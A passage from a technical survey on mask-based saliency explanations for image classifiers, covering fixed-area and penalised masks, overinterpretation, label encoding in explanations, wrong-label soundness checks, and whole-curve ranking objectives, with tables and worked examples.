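Fixing the size also requires a separate optimisation for each size. At 1,600 steps each, six areas take 9,600 steps for one photograph, compared with 300 for the penalised method of 2017. Fong and colleagues applied the same method inside a network, to the 528 channels of a layer in GoogLeNet, where each channel is a grid of values that responds to one kind of pattern. They used 300 steps at each of 21 sizes, or 6,300 in total. In one example, 25 channels were enough to match the original score.

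Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, report that separate searches for different mask areas can select different regions. They instead train a small network that takes a pixel's position and the desired area and returns the pixel's mask value. Each of the 4,000 training steps uses a random area between 2.5% and 20% of the photograph, so one training run produces masks for the whole range. In their examples, the masks grew more continuously and followed the requested area more closely than the original method's. This is close to training over all sizes at once, but the loss doesn't require the masks to be nested. Restarting the network from other random weights sometimes gave a mask that didn't overlap with the first.

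### A single closed outline

Smooth masks can still fall into several fragments. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) allows only one closed outline around a movable centre. A Fourier series, which is a sum of waves, sets the distance from the centre to the outline at each angle. A straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside the region, so the mask can't have holes or separate pieces. With five waves, 13 numbers describe the whole mask, compared with 784 for the 28 by 28 grid that Fong and Vedaldi optimised.

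By default this method penalises area, but with a weight that changes during the search. Let s be the similarity between the network's internal summary of the original photograph and its summary of the masked one, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The weight is

λ_a = min(5, 1 / (1 − s))

The weight on mask area is 1 at s = 0, 2 at s = 0.5, and 5 from s = 0.8 upwards, so the pressure to shrink the mask increases with how much it preserves, up to the cap. At the cap, an extra percentage point of area lowers the total loss only if it improves the rest of the loss, which ranges from −2 to 2, by more than 0.05. The user doesn't have to choose a size, but the cap and the formula still determine one. Karimzadeh and colleagues chose this cap and formula because they worked well across types of image.

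A user who wants a mask of a particular size can replace the area term with λ_a · |area − target|. Karimzadeh and colleagues varied the target from 10% to 70% and drew the outlines of the resulting regions on one photograph. As expected, larger regions preserved more of the original output.

They compared their default masks with fixed-area masks from the 2019 method on 100 ImageNet photographs, using the networks ResNet-50 and DINO. "Inside the object" is the share of the mask that falls within a human annotation. Sparseness is the Gini index, as before.

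| Network and mask | Inside the object | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fixed area | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| ResNet-50, outline | 0.779 | 0.855 |
| DINO, fixed area | 0.758 | 0.910 |
| DINO, outline | 0.814 | 0.899 |

The sparseness of the fixed-area masks is weak evidence about the networks because the researchers chose the area. For a mask of zeros and ones, the Gini index is exactly 1 minus the area, so the value of 0.91, nearly the same for both networks, corresponds to a mask of about 9%. On a benchmark that rewards sparseness, a researcher could score higher just by choosing a smaller area. For the outlines, 0.855 and 0.899 correspond to areas of roughly 14% and 10%, and that difference comes from the search.

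The outlines are tidier than the fixed-area masks, but there is no good evidence that they are more faithful by the paper's test. The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between the attributions and the drop in the prediction when parts of the image are removed. For DINO, the main results give 0.045 for the outlines and −0.052 for the fixed-area masks, but the appendix gives −0.033 and 0.010, which reverses the order. The appendix's confidence intervals for these two DINO results all include zero. For ResNet-50, the fixed-area masks scored higher, 0.091 against 0.050, but the intervals overlap.

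They were also slower, taking 8.6 seconds per image compared with 6.1. Because each outline must enclose a single rounded region, it has to include uninformative pixels that lie between informative ones, and it fits long, thin objects badly. Several outlines can be optimised together to cover several objects, but long, thin objects remain a problem.

### A hard limit on the number of pixels

The areas so far are sums of mask values. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, limit the count itself. They designed the method for a classifier of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, whose inputs show the blood vessels of the retina on a black background. The method minimises the classification loss plus a small total-variation term, subject to

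number of non-zero mask values ≤ α

The count has no useful gradient, so SSplain handles it separately, with a technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of the mask and repeats four steps:

1. Change the mask by gradient descent to lower the loss, while pulling it towards both copies.
2. Update the first copy by keeping the α largest values and setting the others to zero.
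3. Update the second copy by cutting off anything below 0 or above 1.
4. Record how far the mask and its copies still disagree, and use this to correct the next round.

The second step is just sorting, so it needs no gradient. SSplain can limit the L1 sum instead of the count, resetting the limit in each round to the sum of the α largest values. On the retinal images, limiting the count worked as well as limiting the sum or slightly better, and the masks looked much the same. Replacing the count with a sum seems to do little harm, as with the penalised masks of Phang and colleagues.

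Sunger and colleagues normally set α to 50% of the non-zero pixels, but also tried 75, 25, 12.5 and 10%. Performance fell on every measure below 50%. The classifier's accuracy was lower under insertion and higher under deletion, and the selected vessels were less connected.

An insertion test needs an order for all the pixels, but a mask limited to 10% gives the other 90% the same value, zero. Their order is therefore arbitrary, and the mask does badly over most of the curve even if its 10% is well chosen. Some of the decline is probably due to testing the mask at every size when it was built for only one, so the decline doesn't show that the classifier needs half of the vessels. The right limit also depends on the data. Sunger and colleagues used 25% for two other datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

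SSplain took 30 seconds per retinal image on an ordinary processor, while the 2019 method took 222. Part of this gap comes from the settings, since SSplain ran for 50 rounds and the 2019 method for 400 steps. SSplain's starting mask, which used the brightness of each pixel, also helped. It gave better results on every measure than starting with every vessel pixel at 1, even though the second version ran for 400 rounds.

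### Searching for exactly k regions

TRACE, the method of Gu and colleagues, fixes the number of regions kept without using gradients. It samples masks that each keep exactly k of a photograph's 64 regions. It scores every mask by sufficiency, keeps the best fifth, and raises the chance of sampling the regions that appear often in those masks. After five rounds of 32 masks, it returns the best mask from any round.

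The search tries only 160 masks, so its result may not be the best possible. Gu and colleagues estimate the probability of finding a mask close to the best. If 0.5% of all masks scored at least 80% as well as the best one, 160 random draws would include such a mask with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁶⁰, or about 55%. If each round also multiplied the odds of drawing one by 1.5, the probability would rise to about 88%. They assumed both the 0.5% and the 1.5 rather than measuring them.

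The choice of k was tested on 100 photographs that the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 had labelled correctly. A second algorithm extended each mask to a full ranking by greedily adding the most useful remaining region at each step.

| Regions in the starting mask | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy search alone) | 0.839 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 0.124 |
| 6 | 0.870 | 0.124 |
| 8 | 0.872 | 0.120 |
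| 10 | 0.866 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.860 | 0.114 |
| 16 | 0.861 | 0.111 |

Insertion is best at k = 8 regions, but deletion keeps improving up to 16, so the best k depends on the test. The differences are also small. Insertion AUC differs by 0.0035 between k = 4 and k = 8, not much more than the 0.002 difference among three rankings that started from random masks. With another classifier, CLIP RN101, insertion was best at k = 12. These scores probably understate the effect of k on the masks, because the procedure may release some of a mask's regions before the greedy search completes the ranking.

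The masks changed much more than the scores. Only 43% of the four highest-ranked regions in the 8-region mask were also in the 4-region mask, and only 28% of the top four in the 16-region mask were. Two random sets of four regions would share about 6%. None of the 15 comparisons between sizes exceeded 48%, so a larger mask was not just a smaller one with extra regions added. Some of this difference may come from the random search, which could return different masks of similar quality even at the same size. The comparison doesn't include repeated runs at one size, so we can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of mask size.

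### Choosing the size

Someone still has to choose k, α or the area, and a wrong choice can make the mask misleading. With a budget of one piece, the dog's mask contains only the face, and a reader might think that the trunk doesn't matter. An exact area constraint fills the mask to the required size even if the extra parts don't help, so with a budget of four, the mask has to include the lawn, which lowers the probability. SSplain's limit is an upper bound, so it permits smaller masks but doesn't reward them.

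Any single mask size is bound to be wrong for some photographs. When Fong and colleagues tested whether the peak of an attribution falls on the named object, they combined masks covering 2.5 to 20% of the image for one collection of photographs, but 1.8 to 10% for another because its objects were smaller. Choosing sizes this way brings in knowledge about the pictures before anyone runs the classifier, much as choosing λ does, but a size is easier to state and check. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) similarly notes that, for time series, the area constraint lets the user define how much of the data to mask.

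Gu and colleagues' other experiment shows that testing a single size can miss some corrections. They took questions about objects in photographs that two vision-language models had answered wrongly, and showed the models only the 10 regions that TRACE selected. This corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using about 165 model runs per case. The greedy ranking corrected 268 and 298, but took more than 4,000 runs. The ranking had an advantage because an answer counted as corrected if any size along it worked, whereas TRACE was tested only at 10 regions.

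The extremal mask adapts its size to each input, but needs a threshold instead. For the dog, a threshold of 0.90 selects three pieces, 0.80 selects two and 0.50 selects only the face. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) applies the same idea to time series, with a threshold for how precisely the mask must reproduce the prediction. A threshold is easier to interpret than λ because it refers to the model's output, but it doesn't determine the size on its own. In the experiments in *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), explanations generally became smaller as the threshold fell, but at the same threshold one replacement value gave explanations almost three times as large as another.

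## Is a small mask that preserves the prediction a faithful explanation?

A mask that keeps 5% of a photograph and leaves the classifier 99% sure of its label is compact and passes the sufficiency test, but it may not explain the prediction on the full photograph. The classifier may be responding to the shape of the mask rather than to what the kept pixels show, or it may use different pixels when the rest of the photograph is there.

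### Pixels that people cannot read

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for very small sufficient masks in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They used backward selection rather than an L1 penalty. This search starts from the whole photograph, then repeatedly finds the pixel that matters least to the classifier's confidence and replaces it with the average pixel value. The pixels that last longest form the mask. The study therefore tests the general idea that a minimal, sufficient mask is a faithful explanation, whatever method finds it.

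To keep the confidence at 99%, the average mask needed less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every test photograph and measured the accuracy of the same frozen networks, in percent:

| Pixels shown | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| 5%, by backward selection | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| 5%, at random | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |

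The networks were slightly more confident on the selected 5% of pixels than on the whole photographs, but four people who labelled the 5% versions of 100 photographs got only 19.2% right. Guessing gives 10%, and people get about 94% on the originals. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels to stay 90% confident. For "pizza", many of those pixels were on the plate and the table, and for "traffic light", many were in the sky.

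Carter and colleagues conclude that the masks are right and that the classifiers show overinterpretation, a fault in which they find strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful content. As evidence, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training photograph. On test photographs reduced in the same way, these networks reached 92.5, 95.0 and 92.6% accuracy, compared with 50 to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. If the selected pixels do carry a signal about the class, a faithful mask ought to look like nonsense, and a method that favours tidy regions would hide the problem.

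The other possibility is that the search found oddities in how one network responds to a nearly blank image. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on them, and the VGG16 reached 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that different networks rely on different patterns, but oddities specific to the first network would explain it equally well. All of these accuracies measure sufficiency, so they show that a network responds to the 50 pixels when it is given little else, but not that it depends on them when it is given the whole photograph.

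A very small mask may even be a sign that the network has misclassified the image. At every confidence threshold, masks were smaller on average for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about the misclassified photographs. Lower confidence would normally mean that they needed more pixels to reach the threshold.

### Masks that draw a picture

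Masks can also add evidence that the photograph doesn't contain. If a photograph includes a white wall and the replacement value is black, a mask can produce any silhouette by keeping some wall pixels and dropping others, even though every pixel it keeps comes from the photograph. A thin outline covers very little area, so an L1 penalty does little to discourage it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows a case in which a pixel mask with no smoothness term drew a second, artificial barn on a photograph of a barn.

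They measure this with a hallucination score:

(edge pixels in the masked image that are not edges in the original) ÷ (edge pixels in the original)

If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and the masked version has 900, of which 500 are new, the score is 0.25. A second score measures how much output a mask preserves for its size:

(share of the label's probability kept) ÷ (share of the image's information kept)

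Dividing the share of the probability a mask keeps by the share of the information it keeps gives a score that favors small masks that preserve the prediction. A mask that keeps 80% of the probability and 10% of the information scores 8. Kolek and colleagues computed this score and a hallucination score, which measures invented edges, for 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18. When they measured information by entropy, the pixel masks without smoothness ranked first on the ratio. Kolek and colleagues disqualified these masks because they also had the most invented edges, with extremely high hallucination scores.

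Their own method, ShearletX, still penalises sparsity but in a different representation. It rewrites the photograph as a sum of shearlets, which are short, elongated ripples, each with a position, a size and a direction. The mask then multiplies the strength of each shearlet instead of the brightness of each pixel, and noise stands in for what it removes. The search maximises

average of f(masked image) − λ₁ · Σ mᵢ − λ₂ · Σ |pixel values of the kept part|

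The first penalty is the familiar L1 term, applied to shearlets. The second removes blurry patches that the classifier doesn't need.

Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets can't create a new edge in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. This is because shearlet strengths fall off very quickly as the shearlets get finer where an image is smooth, but slowly across a sharp edge. A mask multiplies each strength by a number between 0 and 1, so it can make the strengths fall off faster but never more slowly. Real images only approximate the idealised case. In the test, ShearletX had somewhat higher hallucination scores than the smooth fixed-area masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, but its worst cases were far milder than those of the unsmoothed pixel masks.

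Changing the representation also changes the sparsity prior, from "few pixels matter" to "few edges and textures matter". In a photograph of a child playing a harp, ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child in front of it, which a smooth mask can't do. It also preserved more of the output relative to size than the smooth masks did, partly because two versions of the score measure information by L1 norms much like those ShearletX penalises. ShearletX is also about five times slower and has two coefficients to set. A low hallucination score doesn't establish faithfulness, since a blank image has no edges and scores 0, the best possible value.

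### Masks that carry the answer in their shape

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector takes the whole input and selects which parts to keep, and a predictor predicts the label from those parts alone. They ran one such method, L2X, on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

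A small mask can preserve the prediction without showing the evidence for it, because the position of a single pixel can encode the label. The selector recognises the digit, then picks one of the 784 pixel positions for a 0, another for a 1 and so on, and the predictor learns which position stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding, and they prove that sparsity penalties encourage it. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, then for any penalty that grows with the number of selected features, the best solution selects at most one feature. A 100-pixel mask that shows the digit's shape and a one-pixel code may predict equally well, and the penalty then favours the code.

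To detect encoding, they trained a separate predictor on random masks that kept each pixel with probability one half. This evaluator, EVAL-X, never sees the selector's choices during training, so it can't learn the code. They also built a method called REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way, and a control called BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's optimiser but trains both networks together. The accuracies on MNIST, in percent, were:

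| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The proof applies only to networks that are trained together. A frozen classifier can't learn that a pixel in the top left corner stands for "7", so an L1 mask optimised against it can't use such an arbitrary code. Jethani and colleagues say that methods with a frozen classifier, including Dabkowski and Gal's, have a different problem, which is that masked images are unlike the classifier's training images.

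A subtler form of encoding doesn't need joint training. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define an explanation as encoding if, for some selections v that occur with positive probability,

P(label | the method chose parts v, with values a) ≠ P(label | parts v have values a)

In words, knowing which parts the method chose reveals something about the label that the parts themselves don't. One of their examples has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation limited to one feature can show a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Suppose it shows that a is 1. Given that the method chose a, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. But knowing only that a is 1, without knowing c, the probability is

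0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.7

The difference comes from c, which decides which feature matters but never appears in the explanation. A reader would conclude that c is irrelevant.

When the mask can show only one feature, even a good evaluator scores the explanation that hides c higher than the one that shows only c. Under an ideal EVAL-X, the average log-probability of the label is −0.44 when c is hidden and −0.69 when only c is shown, where values nearer 0 are better. Showing c together with the relevant feature scores −0.33 and encodes nothing, but the size limit rules it out because it takes two features.

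Puli and colleagues found the same thing with REAL-X. They built images from four patches, two coloured and two showing a cat or a dog, and a colour determined which animal patch set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the animal that set the label and left out the colour on every image. Its predictor never learned from the selector's choices, so training the two separately doesn't prevent this kind of encoding.

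The language model Llama 3 was also asked for the sentiment of short film reviews and for the words behind its answer, and was told to include every word the selection was based on. The first sentence of each review used one adjective for the day and one for the film. The second sentence either left them unchanged or told the reader to swap them. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was right.

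The definition also applies to frozen models if the label comes from the model's output instead of the data. But neither group measured encoding in masks optimised image by image against a frozen classifier, so it is unknown how common encoding is in such masks.

Encoding also weakens part of the case for overinterpretation. Jethani and colleagues object to tests that retrain a network on masked inputs, because the new network can learn whatever code the masks contain. Carter and colleagues ran this kind of test. They used backward selection to choose the pixels in each photograph that supported the original network's prediction, so the pixels' positions may reveal that prediction to a new network. The new networks came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy, which is consistent with their having learned a code. Testing the selected pixels with a network trained on random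 masks would help show whether the signal lies in the pixels' values or their positions.

### A mask for the wrong label

A frozen classifier may still respond to the shape of a mask, because the positions of grey pixels can carry a signal of their own. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, test for this by using the same method to find a mask that supports a wrong label. In one example, a classifier assigned a photograph a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". For that photograph, the mask for "bird" had an insertion AUC of about 0.90, and the mask for "frog" had one of about 0.71. Someone who saw only the second mask and its score might well believe that the classifier had predicted "frog". Masks for wrong labels don't always score this high, and one for "cat" on a photograph of a ship reached only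 0.18.

Gupta and colleagues borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let f be the probability of a label on the full photograph and g the insertion AUC of the mask for that label, with grey as the replacement value. Leaving out two small thresholds that prevent tiny probabilities from dominating, the scores are

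completeness = min(g / f, 1)

soundness = min(f / g, 1)

Completeness is low when the label scores lower with the mask than with the full photograph, and soundness is low when it scores higher. For a photograph of a desk, the classifier gave "desk" 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak smoothness penalty, the masks scored 0.70 for "desk" and 0.29 for "desktop computer", so completeness was perfect but soundness for the second label was only 0.13 / 0.29, or about 0.45. With ten times the penalty, the scores were 0.65 and 0.15, so completeness for "desk" fell slightly, to 0.97, and soundness for "desktop computer" rose to almost 0.9.

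They found masks by minimising −log f plus an L1 penalty, using pixels from random training photographs as replacements. On CIFAR-10 they kept the L1 coefficient at 0.001, varied the weight of the total-variation term, and made masks for the top two labels of each of 1,600 photographs. The table gives the worse of the two labels' scores, averaged over photographs.

| Total-variation weight | Completeness | Soundness |
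|---|---|---|
| 0 (L1 only) | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The L1-only masks are the most complete and the least sound. The soundness formula in this experiment counts any f below 0.1 as 0.1, so when the classifier gives the runner-up label a low probability, a score of 0.17 means an insertion AUC of about 0.59. Sparsity and sufficiency together did not prevent the method from producing masks that strongly supported a label the classifier had rejected.

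Smoothness lowers completeness because it restricts the search. A mask that has to be smooth can't pick out the best scattered pixels, so it supports its label less well, whichever label that is. The wrong label loses more because scattered pixels are most of what it has. Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up a contribution from each part and looks at the sign of the total. Suppose eight parts contribute

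+2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1

The total is +4, so the label is positive. A mask that can include any parts can select the four negative ones, which add up to −4 and "explain" a negative label. If the mask has to be a run of four neighbouring parts, every run adds up to +2, so no mask supports the negative label. The general theorem states that when the parts are shuffled at random, runs of a suitable length are very likely to have the same sign as the total. Total variation was introduced to make masks look natural, and this result gives a reason for using it that doesn't depend on human taste.

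A useless map can score fairly well for soundness because it doesn't support any label well, so comparisons between methods need some care. On 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the masks of Fong and Vedaldi scored 0.57 for completeness and 0.60 for soundness, while a map of random numbers scored 0.38 and 0.69. Phang and colleagues' masks scored 0.71 and 0.84, but their network gives the same mask for every label, so it never makes a mask to support a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues' own default masks scored 0.84 on both.

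The control also assumes that a low probability means weak evidence. In a photograph of elephants and zebras, a classifier may give "elephant" nearly all the probability because the labels compete for it. A mask that hides the elephants then sharply raises the probability of "zebra" and gets a poor soundness score, although the zebras are there and the classifier can recognise them. Gupta and colleagues leave photographs with several correct labels as an open problem, and they recommend both scores as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to deploy. For a photograph with one clear object, though, the wrong-label mask is very informative because it uses the same photograph, classifier and penalty. If it does almost as well as the mask for the right label, the right label's good score means little.

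### Changing what surrounds the mask

The masks above had to preserve the output against one chosen background, such as grey or the average pixel. A much stricter requirement comes from formal logic. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that fixes the prediction, so that every possible input with the same values on those features gets the same class, whatever the background. An outline that preserves the prediction on grey would not meet this requirement if replacing the grey with a lawn changed the class.

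Few small masks of photographs would pass as faithful explanations. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug mask fails because adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to newt. Their masks also grew more than tenfold under stricter requirements, so a small mask is small partly because the requirements are loose.

For a photograph, the formal requirement is probably too strict to be useful. It covers every possible combination of pixel values, including static and images designed to fool the classifier, so a mask that meets it might have to keep nearly the whole photograph. Work on probabilistic explanations relaxes the requirement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also relaxes it, by defining faithfulness only for a stated family of interventions.

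Gupta and colleagues found better masks on Imagenette when they replaced the removed pixels with random training photographs instead of grey during the search. The kept pixels then had to support the label against many competing backgrounds. Completeness rose from 0.64 to 0.84 and soundness from 0.76 to 0.84. They computed both scores with grey replacements, so the masks optimised with photographs did better even under the conditions used to optimise the grey masks.

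An input can also have several abductive explanations, perhaps one for each dog in the photograph of two dogs. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* describes formal feature attribution, which combines all of them, or as many as a program can find, into one importance score per feature. The result contains more information about the prediction than a single minimal mask, but it is larger.

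### Compactness and correctness measured separately

If small explanations tended to be more faithful, the two properties should rise together across methods. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, measured both for ten ways of scoring the importance of image regions, three of them variants of their own method, CDAM. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several objects in each. Their Compactness score is the share of pixels whose importance is at most 5% of the maximum. For fidelity, they blurred pixels from the least important upwards, then from the most important downwards, and took the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. A larger area means that the order of the pixels matches their effect better. Here are six of the ten:

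| Method | Compactness score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance Propagation | 0.48 | 643 |
| GradCAM | 0.54 | 643 |
| Smooth CDAM | 0.75 | 827 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.80 | −4 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.88 | 439 |
| CDAM | 0.88 | 632 |

Relevance Propagation gives the least compact maps of the ten methods, but its fidelity is slightly higher than that of CDAM, which ties for the most compact. SmoothGrad's maps are compact, but its importance ranking is useless. Across the ten methods, the correlation between the compactness and fidelity scores is about −0.1. Brocki and colleagues call the two measures orthogonal.

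Ten methods, three of them closely related, are too few to rule out a real relationship. They also produce importance maps rather than masks optimised for size, so the result doesn't directly test the L1 penalty. Still, a reader can't infer one property from the other, so a paper that reports only how sparse its explanations are gives no evidence that they are faithful.

### Small for the reader's sake

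Someone who uses an L1 penalty could argue that it is meant only to make masks easier to read, and that faithfulness should be tested separately. Brocki and colleagues take a similar view. They prefer the more compact of two explanations only when both are equally correct and equally sensitive to the class.

The reply is fair about the penalty's purpose, but the penalty acts during the search, before anyone has tested the candidates. It helps decide which explanation the search returns, rather than shortening a faithful one that already exists. In the digit experiments, the more readable candidate was a single pixel with no visible connection to the digit. Legibility is a good reason to choose the smaller of two masks that have both passed a wrong-label control, but a weaker reason to rely on the first mask a penalised search produces.

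Whether a smaller explanation helps also depends on the reader's task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared explanations that give each input feature a weight. They called an explanation sparse if few weights were non-zero, faithful if the weighted sum of the features reproduced the model's output on nearby inputs, and robust if it changed little between similar inputs. They first simulated users with small decision trees, then tested the resulting predictions with real people.

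Faithful explanations helped people predict the model's output and detect whether it had used a forbidden feature. Robust ones helped them judge how the output would change if one feature changed. The value of sparsity depended on how much mental effort the user could make. In the simulation, a user who can make only limited effort adds up just the two features with the largest weights. If five features contribute 0.5, 0.4, −0.35, −0.35 and −0.35, and the sizes of their weights follow the same order, the full sum is −0.15, but this user gets 0.9 and predicts the wrong decision. If only two weights are non-zero, the user's sum equals the full sum.

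The same zeros can do harm in other tasks. Nofshin and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who must check whether a model used an applicant's gender in a loan decision. If gender had a small effect, a sparse explanation may set its weight to zero, and the employee would approve an illegal decision.

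## What does an objective over the whole curve ask for?

The bank employee missed the effect of gender because the explanation came in only one size, which left gender out. A ranking of all the features would include gender, and the employee could find it by reading further down the list. A whole-curve objective trains the ranking to be good at every cutoff, since a reader may stop anywhere.

Let f(S) be the model's output when a mask keeps the parts in S and replaces the others. A ranking of n parts gives a nested series of sets S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ, where S_k holds the first k parts. Choose a probability p(k) for each budget k. The objective is to find the ranking that maximises

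p(1) · f(S₁) + p(2) · f(S₂) + … + p(n) · f(Sₙ)

A whole-curve objective averages the output over budgets k drawn at random from p(k). If every budget is equally likely, it is the insertion AUC, calculated as a plain average. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the best ranking as the one that maximises this average. Arora and colleagues write the same idea as an expected loss to minimise.

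The formula has no area term. A mask with budget k always keeps k parts, so training can't improve the result by shrinking masks, only by changing which parts come early. A useful part ranked second raises the output at every budget from 2 upwards, but the same part ranked tenth helps only from 10 upwards, so training moves useful parts to the front.

For a photograph of 50,176 pixels, the full sum takes 50,176 runs of the classifier, but a random sample of budgets gives a good estimate. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the chance that an estimate from m random budgets is off by more than t is at most about 2e^(−2mt²), according to a bound from Møller and colleagues. So 185 budgets are enough to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however many pixels the photograph has. Training can use far fewer budgets per step because the errors average out over many steps, and Arora and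 colleagues use only one.

### Four pieces of a cat

Suppose a photograph has four pieces. A is a cat's tail, B and C are the two halves of its face, and D is a patch of wall. The invented probabilities of "cat" are:

| Pieces kept | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| B or C | 0.1 |
| A | 0.5 |
| A with B or C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 1.0 |

Adding D never changes the output. Half a face is nearly useless, but the two halves together are better evidence than the tail.

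A penalty on the number of pieces, with λ = 0.2, gives the tail a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, the face 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and all three useful pieces 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The best set is the face, {B, C}. The whole-curve objective with equal weights gives a different answer:

| Ranking | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7625 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

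The tail ranks first because it is by far the best single piece. But the top two pieces in this ranking are the tail and half a face, which together give an output of 0.55, while the whole face would give 0.9.

If the output at k = 2 counts twice, the weighted sums are 0.5 + 1.1 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.6 with the tail first and 0.1 + 1.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.9 with the face first, so putting the face first scores higher. Putting the tail first gains 0.40 at k = 1 and loses 0.35 at k = 2, so the order reverses once k = 2 has only about 14% more weight than k = 1.

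### Sizes that a penalty skips

Varying λ in the cat example gives the following best sets:

- λ below 0.1: {A, B, C}
- λ from 0.1 to 0.4: {B, C}
- λ from 0.4 to 0.5: {A}
- λ above 0.5: nothing

This sweep finds the best set of each size from one to three pieces. No ranking can do that, because the best single piece isn't in the best pair.

If the tail alone gives 0.2 instead of 0.5, the sweep skips one-piece masks, because selecting one would require λ to be both below 0.2 and above 0.7. On a plot of the best output at each size, a straight line from no pieces (0) to two pieces (0.9) passes through 0.45 at one piece. Some λ selects a single piece exactly when its output is above that line, so the sweep finds the tail at 0.5 but not at 0.2.

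Soussen, Idier and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* for a different problem, rebuilding a signal from as few components as possible. They prove that a set found with a count penalty is the best of its size, except perhaps at the few values of λ where the solution switches. Two sets of the same size incur the same penalty, so only their errors can separate them. But the best set of a given size may not be the solution for any λ.

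Replacing the count with a sum of continuous mask values closes these gaps when the error and the penalty are both convex, but a neural network's error generally isn't, so gaps can remain. Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable example in which the goal is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit between 0 and 1. Replacing the limit with a penalty c · sin(x) puts the minimum at 90° when c is below 1 and at 0° when c is above 1. The solution to the original problem lies between these angles, and no value of c makes it a minimum, even though x is continuous.

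A ranking gives a mask at every size, but the mask at a given size can be poor. When the tail is worth 0.2, the face-first ranking has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.6875. But its one-piece mask is half a face, with an output of 0.1, when the tail would have given 0.2.

### What nesting costs

A standard measure of a ranking's shortfall comes from the theory of projects built in stages, such as bridges or power lines, which must be useful before they are finished. It is the largest ratio, across all sizes, of the best possible value to the value the ranking achieves. For the original cat, this is 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64, for the tail-first ranking (at k = 2) and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the face-first ranking (at k = 1). Doubling the weight on k = 2 selects the face-first ranking despite its much larger ratio, because an average can hide a failure at one size.

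The worst ratio has no upper limit in general. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2017) shows this with flow through a network. Suppose a tiny link works on its own, while a much larger route needs two links and carries nothing until both are in place. Building the tiny link first leaves almost no flow after two steps, when the large route could have been open, but starting with the large route leaves no flow after one step. Two pieces of a mask that are useful only together have the same effect.

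The guarantees improve as the assumptions get stronger:

| How parts combine | Worst ratio that some ordering can always achieve |
|---|---|
| Each part adds a fixed amount | 1 |
| A part adds less to a larger set | Between 1.25 and 1.373 |
| No extra value from combinations | Between 2.246 and 2.618 |
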